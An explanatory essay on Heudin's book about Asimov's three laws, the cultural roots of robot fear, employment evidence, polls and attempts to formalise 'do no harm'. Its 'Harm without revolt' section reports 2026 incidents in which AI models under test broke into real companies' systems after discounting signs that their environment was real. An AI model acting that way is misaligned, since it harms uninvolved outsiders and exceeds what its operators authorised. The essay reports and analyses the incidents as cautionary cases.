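# Jean-Claude Heudin on Asimov's three laws of robotics and whether to fear robots

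## The book, its author and Asimov's three laws

*Les 3 lois de la robotique : Faut-il avoir peur des robots ?* ("The three laws of robotics: should we be afraid of robots?") is a short popular book by the French artificial intelligence researcher Jean-Claude Heudin, published by Science eBook in 2013. Heudin's answer is mostly no. He argues that the fear of robots comes from history and culture and does not match real robotics. But he uses three rules from science fiction to show why people still need to think about the ethics of the machines they make.

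The American writer Isaac Asimov gave the three laws of robotics to the robots in his stories from the early 1940s onwards. Under the laws, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey people, and must protect itself, in that order of importance. Asimov was writing about imaginary machines, more than a decade before anyone built an industrial robot. His laws are therefore an early attempt to write down how a machine ought to behave, not evidence of how real robots behave, and Heudin treats them as such.

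### Heudin's work before the book

Heudin (born 1957) worked in electronics and telecommunications for ten years, then became a professor and director of the research laboratory at the International Multimedia Institute, part of the Léonard de Vinci university centre at La Défense in Paris.

A computer science bibliography lists 21 papers from 1985 to 2018 under the name Jean-Claude Heudin. The earliest is about "behavior rule systems" for controlling industrial processes, so Heudin seems to have begun with machines that follow explicit rules. Around 1990 he was working on real-time artificial intelligence, including an operating system for onboard computers. Two papers from 1996 and 1997 deal with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. Researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce the processes of living things in software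 or machines, often study these grids because very simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. From 2004 most of the papers are about virtual characters, and the later ones are about conversational agents with simulated emotions and more than one personality. One of them describes an emotion engine for a "Living Mona Lisa".

None of the 21 titles contains the word "robot". Titles are a rough guide, but they suggest that Heudin came to the subject more as a specialist in artificial intelligence and artificial creatures than as a builder of physical robots. That background suits the historical half of the book's argument well, but gives him somewhat less authority on what robots in factories and homes can do.

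Heudin had long prepared for the historical half of the 2013 book. In *Les créatures artificielles* (2007), a 494-page history, he traced artificial beings through more than two thousand years of art, myth, science and engineering. His examples include the Golem (the clay figure of Jewish legend), Frankenstein's monster, the automata of the Enlightenment, the Terminator, robot dogs and computer viruses. The publisher, Odile Jacob, gives the book the English title *Artificial Life* (2008) and describes its three parts. The first runs from Palaeolithic paintings to the early 1980s, when traditional artificial intelligence and the robots based on it went into decline. The second covers computer networks, virtual reality and video games, and the third looks ahead to scientific, cultural and ethical challenges. The publisher also raises the question of whether people should lose their fear of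 artificial life. Heudin was therefore already working close to the subject of the 2013 book about five years earlier, with many more examples than a short e-book could hold.

### The argument in three steps

The 2013 book's author, title, publisher and year are confirmed, as is the outline of its argument in the publisher's description. Other details are unconfirmed. Press notices suggest that the e-book was out by March 2013 and that the French radio station France Inter mentioned it that April. Notices from February 2015 describe the book as newly published, so a print edition may have appeared then. Its reported length is 132 pages.

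According to the description, Heudin starts from a common reaction. When people talk about robots they wonder about the future, with an underlying anxiety that machines will one day supplant human beings and even make them disappear. He then argues in three steps:

1. The anxiety has historical and cultural origins.
2. It does not reflect the reality of robotics.
3. Reflection on Asimov's laws nevertheless shows that people need to think about ethics, individually and collectively, and to put human beings back at the centre of robotics and of science and technology in general.

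A fear learned from old stories can still be justified, just as a child who learns to fear wolves from fairy tales is right about some wolves. To show that the fear of robots is out of touch with robotics, Heudin needs evidence about robots, and his evidence concerns only the machines of 2013. The fear that machines will supplant people also calls for different evidence from the fear that they will make people disappear, since machines could replace people in a great many jobs without coming anywhere near eliminating humanity.

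In the third step, marked by the word "nevertheless", Heudin shifts the worry from the robot to the people around it. Even if a robot has no wish to rebel, its makers may have built it carelessly or its owners may put it to bad use. On this view, the old stories direct attention to the robot when it belongs on the people. This step is compatible with the second, that the fear of robots is mistaken, but does not depend on it, since dangerous robots would give people even more reason to think about ethics.

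The description leaves out almost everything between the steps, including a list of the origins Heudin has in mind and all of his evidence about real robots. It also doesn't make clear what he takes from the laws. He may regard them as a workable sketch of what a safe robot needs, to be filled in through ethical reflection, or as an instructive failure which shows that people have to reflect because no list of rules can do it for them. The emphasis on human beings at the centre slightly favours the second reading, but the outline fits both.

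### The text of the laws and where it came from

In full, the three laws amount to this:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, and must not, by failing to act, let a human being come to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless those orders conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, provided that doing so does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

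The wording of the laws ranks them. The Second and Third Laws each contain an exception for the laws above them, so a robot must obey a lower law only when it can also satisfy every higher one. In the fiction, the laws come from the "Handbook of Robotics", 56th edition, dated 2058, and engineers build them into each robot's "positronic" brain. Decades after writing the three laws, Asimov added the zeroth law, which concerns humanity as a whole and ranks above the other three.

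Sources give different dates for the laws, partly because they count from different events. Asimov traced the laws to a conversation on 23 December 1940 with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. The First Law was published alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, and all three appeared in "Runaround" in March 1942.

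Asimov and Campbell each credited the other with the three laws. Asimov said that Campbell had formulated them, while Campbell said that they were already implicit in Asimov's first robot stories and only needed stating. Asimov's friend Randall Garrett later called the laws the product of a partnership between the two, and Asimov gladly adopted that version.

The order of the stories supports much of Campbell's account. Asimov wrote his first robot story in May 1939, a few days after meeting Earl and Otto Binder, two brothers who had just published a story about a sympathetic robot. Campbell rejected it as too similar to a story he had already printed, and it came out elsewhere in September 1940 as "Strange Playfellow". Its robot, Robbie, snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor. Asimov had therefore written about a harmless, protective robot before the December conversation, which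 probably added the explicit wording and the ranking of the laws. Readers who know the stories only from the collection *I, Robot* (1950) can easily miss this, because Asimov revised two of the early ones for the book to refer to all three laws.

Asimov said he added the First Law's clause about inaction because of "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by the Victorian writer Arthur Hugh Clough. One of the poem's mock commandments forbids killing but excuses the reader from working too hard to keep anyone alive, and Asimov wanted to rule out that excuse. The clause makes the First Law far more demanding than a ban on violence, since a robot that hurts nobody can still break it by failing to prevent harm.

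### Against the robot revolt

When Asimov began writing, the standard robot story ended with the robot destroying its creator, a pattern set by Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which made the word "robot" famous, ended with artificial workers rebelling and wiping out humanity. The information technology consultant Roger Clarke examined Asimov's alternative at length in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993). He quotes Asimov complaining that he soon tired of the old plot and describing his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

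Asimov justified his change of taste by arguing that, although knowledge has its dangers, people can use it to build barriers against them instead of retreating from it. He later added that the laws are not special to robots and that almost every tool already embodies something like them. A tool should be safe to use, do its job well unless that would endanger the user, and stay in one piece unless its use or someone's safety requires otherwise. On this view, a robot that attacks its owner is a defective product. Ordinary tools already have safety features. A screwdriver has a handle for grip, and a safety switch cuts the power when current leaks out of a circuit and might be passing through a person.

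The comparison explains much of why Asimov found robot revolts silly, but it depends on the assumption that the makers know how to build the safeguard. Toolmakers know how to put a handle on a screwdriver, while Asimov could simply declare that his fictional engineers knew how to put "do not harm a human being" into a brain.

Asimov called the fear that an artificial creature will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex", after the scientist in Shelley's novel. He used the term in his stories, where many ordinary people distrust robots, especially those that look human. He also used it in his own voice, in a passage that an unsigned web article, *three laws of Asimov* (2019), reproduces in French. Asimov recalled that in his early attempts he tended to treat the robot as a kind of toy, harmless and absorbed in the work it was designed for. It put up with rough treatment from children,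 while many adults with the complex insisted on seeing it as a deadly danger.

The term "Frankenstein complex" is useful but slanted, because calling a fear a complex treats it as a psychological problem before anyone has checked whether it is justified. The term is also narrower than the anxiety Heudin starts from. Frankenstein's creature takes revenge on its maker, whereas machines could supplant human beings without malice and without targeting anyone in particular.

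Asimov disliked the familiar plot in which machines rebel. Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* draws on his book of that name but, as *three laws of Asimov* points out, returns to that plot.

### A supply of plots

Asimov's second use for the laws was in tension with the first. Having ruled out robot revolts, he needed another source of conflict, and the laws provided it. In a typical story, a robot does something baffling, and the human characters have to work out how the laws led to it. In "Runaround", the trouble comes from a valuable robot whose makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself. Clarke quotes Asimov as saying that the laws were just ambiguous enough to provide the conflicts his stories required, and that, to his relief, he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. The critic James Gunn counted twenty-nine variations on the theme.

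This double purpose limits what anyone can infer from the stories. To answer *Frankenstein*, Asimov needed laws that made robots safe to live with, but he also needed those laws to misfire regularly so that he had plots. He chose both outcomes, so neither the misfires nor the robots' safety is good evidence of how often real rules would fail. The stories are more useful for showing the kinds of difficulty that a short list of rules can run into, and a reader can check each one without believing that positronic brains are possible.

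Clarke reads them in much the same way, as a thought experiment on a design, asking whether a set of rules could give people reliable control over partly autonomous machines. He concedes that it may seem unfair to analyze a literary device this way, but defends doing so because the laws are so familiar to roboticists and software developers that they influence the field, perhaps without anyone noticing. His best example is Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1958. Engelberger attributed his fascination with robots to reading Asimov, and later asked him to write the foreword to a robotics manual. This is good evidence that the stories drew people into robotics, but not that Engelberger or anyone else designed a robot around the laws.

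When people asked Asimov whether the laws would govern real robots once robots could choose between courses of action, he said yes, because the laws were the only way for rational human beings to deal with robots, or with anything else. He added that he always remembered, sadly, that human beings are not always rational.

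## Why people fear robots, and whether the fear is justified

The historical and cultural origins Heudin has in mind may be instinct, religion, the fear of technical upheaval, and culture. These are the four listed in *three laws of Asimov*, the unsigned web article that reproduces Asimov's remarks on the Frankenstein complex. The article looks like a machine translation of a French dossier, probably from the popular science site Futura, and one paragraph is still in French. Its examples overlap with those in Heudin's *Les créatures artificielles*, so he may well have written the original. Since this is unconfirmed, it is safer to credit the list to an anonymous writer.

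Heudin gave the religious explanation, one of the four, under his own name in an interview with Bec (2020). The interview appears in *La représentation de l'« intelligence artificielle » dans les œuvres audiovisuelles de science-fiction*, a master's thesis at Sorbonne University.

### Instinct and religion

According to the anonymous writer, people who meet a humanlike robot are usually attracted to it and curious about a being that resembles them, but almost at once a deeper fear that it may be a threat checks their curiosity. The writer traces this reaction to our descent from social animals, which accept or reject an individual depending on whether they recognise it as one of the group.

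The writer cites no experiment. The computer scientist Ponce argues more simply in *Robots, monstres et légendes* that robots frighten us because they are not like us. In 1970, however, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as the robots become more lifelike, until a close but imperfect likeness makes people uneasy. Mori called this dip the "uncanny valley". The anthropologist Becker (2017), in *The uncanny valley*, connects the discomfort with the moment when people notice that the machine is a robot. This fits the idea of group recognition fairly well, since people first take a humanoid robot for a member of the group and then recognise that it isn't one.

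Mori proposed the uncanny valley as an intuition, without experimental proof, and most robots, such as welding arms, don't look human enough to fall into it. Instinct may therefore explain why people feel uneasy in front of an android. It explains much less of the fear Heudin starts from, that machines will replace people, since someone can have that fear without ever having met a robot.

The religious explanation is based on the Bible. In Genesis, God shapes Adam from clay and breathes life into him, so creating life belongs to God. The second commandment forbids carved images of anything in heaven, on earth or in the waters. The anonymous writer concludes that traditions around the Mediterranean have always condemned the creation of artificial beings. Heudin similarly told Bec that imitating divine creation is a curse that brings punishment. Bec thinks this partly explains Western fear,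 and adds that the fear is rare in Asia, where people tend to see artificial creatures as tools and helpers.

The word "always" is too strong. Bec also mentions the Greek god Hephaestus, who built automata to serve the other gods, and Greek myth comes from the Mediterranean just as Genesis does. Galatea, one of the creatures in Heudin's history, is a statue that a goddess brings to life as a favour to its sculptor. The Golem is even harder for the theory to explain. The sociologist Dolbeau-Bandin (2022) points out in *La culture des robots* that Jews regard the clay figure as a protector while Christians see it as a destroyer, yet both religions have the same commandment. The commandment also forbids bowing down to the images, which suggests that its main concern is idolatry.

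The contrast with Asia is less certain than it sounds. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese participants were not especially positive about robots, and the least negative were the Americans, who come from a largely Christian country. The sample was too small and unrepresentative to settle the matter, but the results count against a simple division between a fearful West and a relaxed East.

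### Work

The dossier's third explanation for the fear is the effect of machines on work. The anonymous writer argues that throughout history people have seen machines both as a way to make work less painful and as an evil that enslaves them on behalf of a dominant class. Robots have already replaced workers on many production lines, especially in the car industry. As a result, people have a latent anxiety about falling behind and losing their jobs to something cheaper. Working-class people, whom the changes affect directly, feel it most.

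This fear is much older than the word "robot". In a Gresham College lecture, the historian Endersby (2022) dates the first robot in British factories to 1835, based on a description from that year of a "machine apparently instinct with the thought, feeling, and tact of the experienced workman". The machine was the self-acting spinning mule, which mill owners had asked an engineer to develop because the skilled spinners kept going on strike. The spinners therefore had reason to see it as a threat even without a myth.

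Economists have tested whether the fear of losing work to robots is justified. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in employment by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. In Germany, which used far more robots, Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, also found job losses in manufacturing, but new jobs in services made up for them. Many of the German workers stayed with the same employer but did different work.

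Robots did take jobs, but only some countries ended up with fewer jobs overall. The results are more mixed than either "robots steal our jobs" or "the fear does not match reality" suggests. Most of the evidence also comes from industrial arms that repeat one movement, so it may be a poor guide to machines that can learn many tasks.

The paragraph that the translator left in French adds the owners' fear of robots. The writer observes that robots are tireless new workers, but that masters always live in fear of a slave revolt and of punishment by the gods. This fear of revolt is nearly the opposite of a worker's fear of losing a job to a robot that does exactly what its owner wants.

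### Stories

The dossier's last explanation is cultural. Nineteenth-century Romantic writers, who drew on myth and religion and were troubled by the industrial revolution, gave artificial creatures a bad reputation. In a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann, a man falls in love with Olympia, an automaton he believes is human. Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, and Balzac, Poe, Mérimée and Villiers de l'Isle-Adam all wrote about cursed creatures in some form. Dolbeau-Bandin notes that in fiction of the period, a single man commonly makes the creature, and it often escapes him.

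Asimov largely agreed with this diagnosis. According to Aberystwyth University, he thought Shelley's novel and its stage and film versions had been enormously influential. He saw the fear of technology as an understandable but regrettable suspicion of anything new, and admitted to being a technophile.

Fiction also contains many friendly robots, which makes it harder to blame stories for the fear. Dolbeau-Bandin's catalogue includes the docile R2-D2 and C-3PO of *Star Wars*, the Japanese boy robot Astro (1952), and Robby in *Forbidden Planet*, whose programming follows Asimov's laws. If people simply absorbed their attitudes from stories, these robots should have made them less afraid. Perhaps frightening stories are more memorable, or perhaps audiences liked them because they were already worried about machines.

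The fear of robots also has more recent influences than the Romantics, possibly including advertising. The psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, whose work Université Paris Cité describes, blames the media and large technology companies for repeatedly inviting people to see robots as creatures with exceptional powers, which he says produces both fascination and fear. Amélie Cordier, an engineer whom Bec interviewed, thinks the name "artificial intelligence" adds to the fear, and that people would be far less afraid of a "computerised cognitive method".

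Tracing the fear of robots to instinct, scripture or Gothic novels does not show whether the danger is real. The fear of losing work, however, is partly a response to things that have happened. A Spanish car worker who has watched robots arrive on the line has some evidence for it. The dossier presents all four causes side by side, which makes the best-founded fear look as if it, too, were simply inherited from the past.

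### What people tell pollsters

The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys from the year before the book onwards help show how widespread the anxiety was. In February and March 2012, interviewers questioned 26,751 people in the 27 countries then in the European Union. Of these, 70% had a positive view of robots, and 88% agreed that robots were necessary for jobs too hard or too dangerous for people.

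But 70% also agreed that robots steal people's jobs, so many respondents must have both liked robots and worried about them. Sixty per cent wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and disabled people. These answers look more like opinions about where robots belong than a general dread of artificial creatures. The questions did not cover the extinction of humanity, so the survey does not show how many Europeans shared that part of the anxiety Heudin describes.

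The share with a positive view then fell to 64% in late 2014, among 27,801 people, and to 61% in March 2017, among 27,901. The 2017 question asked about robots and artificial intelligence together, which may account for some of the second drop, though not for the first. The first drop, of six points in under three years, is hard to explain by Genesis or the instincts of great apes, because neither changed in that time. They may make people ready to fear robots, but something more recent must have caused the drop.

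In a later Eurobarometer, published in 2025 and based on interviews from spring 2024, the European Commission asked about robots and AI at work. More than 60% of respondents viewed them positively, while 84% thought they needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 American adults from June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In October 2026 the pollster AP-NORC titled its survey of American adults *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

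These American polls are about AI in general, and most respondents were probably thinking of chatbots. People's worries have shifted from robots towards software since Heudin wrote, so a test of his verdict has to cover software.

Public alarm about robots has outpaced the technology before. According to *robots vs algorithmes* (2022), killer robots, automated labour and life with artificial beings were already prominent topics of public debate during the two earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI. Those waves ended when the technology failed to deliver what its promoters had promised, so we can learn little from them about what happens when the machines work, or whether the third alarm will also prove false.

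### What robots could do in 2013 and what they do now

Heudin's verdict was well founded when he gave it. Brown (2012) reported in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* that autonomous robots were at work in warehouses and factories and that South Korea planned to use some as jailers. Google was testing self-driving cars. Outside such settings, robots were clumsy. In December 2013, the American defence research agency DARPA held trials in which robots had up to thirty minutes for each of eight tasks, such as climbing a ladder or clearing debris, and many still failed.

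Oudeyer, a research director at the French computing institute Inria, had written in a 2009 text quoted by Dolbeau-Bandin that people see robots through novels, manga and films, in which robots speak fluently and move and handle objects like living beings. Real robots, he wrote, coped very badly with the complexity and variability of a home. Le Monde's *Vivre avec les robots, entre mythe et réalité* similarly concluded that humanoids were not about to arrive in people's living rooms. Bruno Maisonnier, whose company Aldebaran Robotics made the small humanoid Nao, was telling the same newspaper that robots would be the smartphones of tomorrow.

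This was a strong reply to the fear of a robot uprising, but even then it was a weak reply to the fear of being replaced at work, because a machine can weld car doors without being able to cross a living room.

The technical gap has since narrowed considerably. In early 2018, the American company Boston Dynamics released a video of its four-legged robot Spot opening a heavy self-closing door with an arm mounted where a head would be. CNRS Le journal's *Robots* recounts that a murderous robot dog had done almost the same in the television series *Black Mirror* less than two months earlier. French researchers were still offering reassurance in 2020. Luc Julia, co-creator of the voice assistant Siri, told Bec that a machine can perform one narrow task extremely well, while a human can do many. Vie publique, a French government information site, more cautiously suggested that robots might eventually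 become as versatile as people.

Recent results support the cautious view. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind described a trial in which a humanoid robot running its AI models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. General-purpose language models can now control a robot's body too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The leading systems no longer fit Julia's contrast between the single-task machine and the versatile human.

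A 96% success rate still means one failure in every 25 attempts, which is a lot on a production line, and a factory is far more orderly than a kitchen. Oudeyer's remark about homes may hold for some time. But Heudin's reassurance depended on how far real robots were from fictional ones, so a reader in 2026 cannot rely on it without checking how far apart they are now.

One part of the reassurance has held up better. Nobody has shown that a robot has the loneliness or resentment that drives Frankenstein's creature. People still read feelings and intentions into machines on little evidence. A researcher in CNRS Le journal's *Real Humans revu par les chercheurs (2)* explains that he can program a machine to smile, or to cry out when he bumps into it, and that observers will see their own emotions reflected in a mechanical action. Dolbeau-Bandin notes that a team of human staff produces the social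 media posts of the humanoid robot Sophia, which has well over a hundred thousand followers.

### Harm without revolt

Machines can do damage without feeling resentment. The short French paper *Le Complexe de Frankenstein Revisité* uses the three laws to examine the dangers of an increasingly digital society. It concludes that the fear is justified from a scientific and technical point of view, which is nearly the opposite of Heudin's conclusion. Part of the disagreement arises because Heudin was judging robots, while the paper covers digital technology as a whole, most of which isn't robotic. The paper also places the main problem in how people use the technology, which is close to Heudin's third step. A reader can accept both his account of robots in 2013 and the paper's account of digital risks, but the first doesn't answer the second.

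Several incidents in 2026 made the question concrete. Between July and September, the American company Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the makers intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

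Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed similar cases, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The Anthropic cases do not fit the story of revolt well. A rebel rejects its master's purpose, but these models were pursuing the purpose they had been given. They harmed outsiders who had nothing to do with the test, not the people who made them. Someone expecting Frankenstein's creature would have watched for hostility or deceit and seen little of either.

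Asimov thought of his early robots as harmless because they were absorbed in their work. In 2026 that absorption was the problem, because the models kept working on a task after signs appeared that it was affecting real systems. A careful human tester would have stopped to check. The familiar reassurance that a machine "only does its job" is comforting if the job has safe limits and the machine detects when it has reached them, but neither condition held.

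The literary tradition to which the dossier traces an irrational fear of robots also contains a reasonable warning about them. In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), which is older than *Frankenstein* but less famous, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to make it stop. The broom has no ill will towards him and floods the house by doing as it was told.

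People were partly responsible for these incidents. They had assigned the models to break into computers as an exercise, and had mistakenly exposed real ones. This supports Heudin's shift of attention from the machine to the people around it. But the models should still have stopped when they encountered signs that the computers were real, just as a demolition crew sent to the wrong address should stop when it finds furniture in the rooms and food on the table. Better procedures would have prevented these break-ins, and so would models that gave proper weight to such signs.

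## How the three laws are supposed to work and where they fail

A machine that follows Asimov's laws is supposed to stop before it hurts anyone, whatever its task. To do that, it has to turn three sentences into a procedure that it can run every time it acts:

1. Perceive its surroundings and work out which of the things in them are people.
2. Predict what would follow from each action open to it, including doing nothing.
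3. Discard every action that would injure someone or leave someone to come to harm.
4. Of the actions left, keep those that carry out its orders.
5. Of those, take the one that does least damage to itself.

Engineers have built something similar. In Robohub's *Ethical robots*, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes a controller that generates possible next actions, tests each in an internal simulation, blocks the unsafe ones and chooses among the rest as usual.

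The publisher's description of Heudin's book mentions no specific weakness in the laws. Other writers have found problems throughout the laws, and Clarke, who wrote his analysis for working engineers, lists the most.

### What the steps require

A robot needs a definition of "human" before it can apply the three laws. As Clarke points out, a maker could define the word by skin colour, height or accent. The robot would then obey the First Law perfectly while leaving anyone who didn't fit the definition unprotected.

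Predicting harm is even harder. In one of Asimov's plots, someone commits murder by telling one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. Neither robot knows it is helping to kill someone. A character in the novel *The Naked Sun* complains that roboticists have left key words out of the First Law, which forbids only the harm a robot does "to its knowledge". A robot with no first aid training could also injure someone it is trying to help, for example by moving an accident victim and breaking their spine.

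The laws rank orders below human safety but don't rank one person's orders against another's. One story raises the question of whether a robot must obey a child or a criminal. Clarke gives the example of a robot security guard. If an intruder can order it to do nothing until further notice, and the laws are suspended while it waits, it can't protect the building.

The ranking gives each law strict priority over the ones below it. One way to write this down is to score each action for harm to people, disobedience and damage to the robot, in that order. The robot chooses the action with the lowest first score, using the second score only to break ties and the third only if the first two are tied. The smallest risk to a person therefore outweighs any amount of disobedience and damage to the robot. For example, the robot would choose an action that scores (0, 10, 10) over one that scores (0.001,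 0, 0).

Taken literally, this would make robots nearly useless, because almost everything a robot could do carries some slight risk to somebody. Sometimes every option is harmful, including inaction. When Robbie snatches the little girl out of the tractor's path, for example, he knocks the breath out of her. In such cases, a robot that rejected every harmful option would have none left, so in step 3 it must instead look for the least harmful one, which takes judgement.

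The ranking is also awkward to express in logic. Gagnon (2002), in *L'axiomatique et Les robots d'Isaac Asimov*, tried to write the laws in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The Third Law became roughly "if a robot must protect itself, it must also protect people and obey them". This lists all three duties but doesn't specify which takes priority when the robot can't meet them all. Gagnon concludes that no theorem follows formally from the symbols, because the laws use words with several possible meanings.

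### "Runaround"

"Runaround" is about what happens when robots don't follow the three laws in strict order of priority. On Mercury, two engineers order a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a deposit near their base. A danger at the deposit could destroy the robot.

If the laws followed a strict priority, Speedy would obey the order despite the danger to himself, because as far as he knows, obeying won't hurt anyone. He would walk in and be lost, possibly without bringing back any selenium.

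In the story, the laws act like opposing forces. The engineers gave the order without much emphasis, so it pulls on Speedy only weakly, while his drive to protect himself is unusually strong. As he approaches the deposit, the danger grows until this drive balances the order, and he ends up circling at that distance.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the deposit with a constant strength *a*, and the danger there pushes him away with strength *b*/*r*, where *r* is his distance from the deposit in metres. The two balance when *a* = *b*/*r*, or *r* = *b*/*a*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 20, numbers invented for illustration, he stops approaching at 10 metres. At 20 metres the push is 1, weaker than the pull, so he moves in, and at 5 metres it is 4, so he backs off. Moving around the circle changes neither force, so he can keep circling.

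A firmer order wouldn't free him in this model. Doubling *a* to 4 brings him to 5 metres, but the push grows without limit as he gets closer, so no order is strong enough to get him all the way. In the story, the engineers free him by invoking the First Law. They put themselves in danger and, in the retelling in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be*, tell Speedy that they will die without the selenium.

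Treating the laws as forces, as Asimov does, is in some ways more sensible than ranking them strictly, which would sacrifice a costly machine to a casual request. But it removes the guarantee that a higher law always overrides a lower one. If a strong Third Law can outweigh a weak order, a very forceful order might also outweigh a small injury to a person. Clarke notes that in the later novels the strength of each law varies with the robot's programming, its experience and the circumstances. An owner would then find it hard to predict what the robot will do.

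### What counts as harm

In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. It can detect disappointment and humiliation, and it treats them as injuries the First Law forbids. When a colleague recites the law, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin asks him what kind of harm it covers, and he says every kind.

The robot's reading is a reasonable interpretation of the wording, since cruelty hurts people. But a comforting lie can do more harm later than the truth would have done at once, and the First Law gives no way to compare the two. HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) observes that people have instincts, emotions and what lawyers call the judgement of a "reasonable person" to help them. Even so, their legal systems contain far more than three laws.

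In *The First Law of Robotics*, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to define harm in terms a program could check. They worked on planners, programs that assemble a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files to do it.

They solved this by leaving harm in general undefined and letting people list conditions that the agent must not disturb. A plan respects such a "dont-disturb" constraint if whatever satisfied the condition at the start still satisfies it after every step. The agent doesn't have to fix violations that existed at the start. For example, if someone wants all their files kept private and one was already public, the agent may leave it public.

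Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares the action's effects with each constraint. Suppose every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner is evaluating whether to delete a research paper that has no copy. The paper still exists, so the planner can't go ahead on the grounds that it is already gone, and deletion always destroys files, so there are no conditions it could avoid to keep the paper safe. It can copy the paper to tape first and then delete it without violating the constraint. If it can't make a copy, it must free disk space some other way or, if there isn't one, refuse the order.

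Weld and Etzioni also had a weaker constraint, "restore", which orders can override. It covers things the agent should put back when it finishes, such as open drawers or files it has decompressed. Asimov has one law about harm, which ranks above obedience, whereas Weld and Etzioni rank serious damage above obedience and mess below it. This is an improvement, because an assistant that refused every job that left a drawer open would be impractical.

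The checking is fast, but it works only if the agent knows everything relevant about its starting situation, nothing else changes the world while the agent works, and every action has fully predictable effects. Someone also has to think of the conditions beforehand. "Do not delete files without a copy" is easy to write down, but the robot in "Liar!" would need a list of everything that might upset each person it meets. Weld and Etzioni didn't claim to have found the right definition of harm, and called their paper "a call to arms".

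### Harm through inaction

"Little Lost Robot" deals with the second half of the First Law. Some people's work briefly exposes them to gamma radiation, at a level that does them little harm, and robots keep rushing in to "rescue" them. Officials therefore obtain robots whose First Law only forbids injuring people. The change makes the work possible but creates a loophole. A robot could drop a heavy weight above someone without breaking the law, because it would know it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, gravity would be doing the harm, and the robot would have no duty to step in.

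The clause about inaction closes a gap in the ban on injury, so it can't simply be dropped when it gets in the way. But keeping it creates other problems. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints so that an agent would also stop other people from breaking them. They expected users to find this extremely annoying, because the agent wouldn't know what people were trying to do and might tidy up while they were still working. In a complicated world, it might also spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent and neglect useful work.

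Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested the clause on real machines. They put small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. One robot, called A after Asimov, had a destination to reach and a simulator to predict what would happen on the way. A second robot, standing in for a human, drove straight ahead and steered away from obstacles but couldn't detect the hole.

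Every half second, the simulator tried about 30 possible actions for A, looking ten seconds ahead. The researchers explain the scoring with a simpler case, in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole and 0 means safe and 10 means fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
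| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, which here means bumping into them, something a flat ban on injury would forbid. Winfield explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, but that it is much harder to see how to build one that acts from duty. The robot that came closest to Asimov's First Law in this experiment did so by comparing outcomes, even though the law sounds like a duty.

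Robot A avoided the hole every time when it was alone in the arena. With one stand-in robot present, A always left its route and cut across the stand-in's path, which made the stand-in swerve away from the hole.

The researchers then added a second stand-in, so that two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. A blog post by Winfield (2014), also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs. Robot A saved one of the two in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it saved neither, although there was time to save one. It would start towards one robot, turn towards the other almost at once, and arrive too late for both.

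This is close to what happened to Speedy. A's program combined a pull towards its destination with a stronger pull towards any robot in danger. When two robots were in equal danger, the pulls towards them were equally strong. If A did save one, it was usually because small accidental differences in position and timing had broken the tie.

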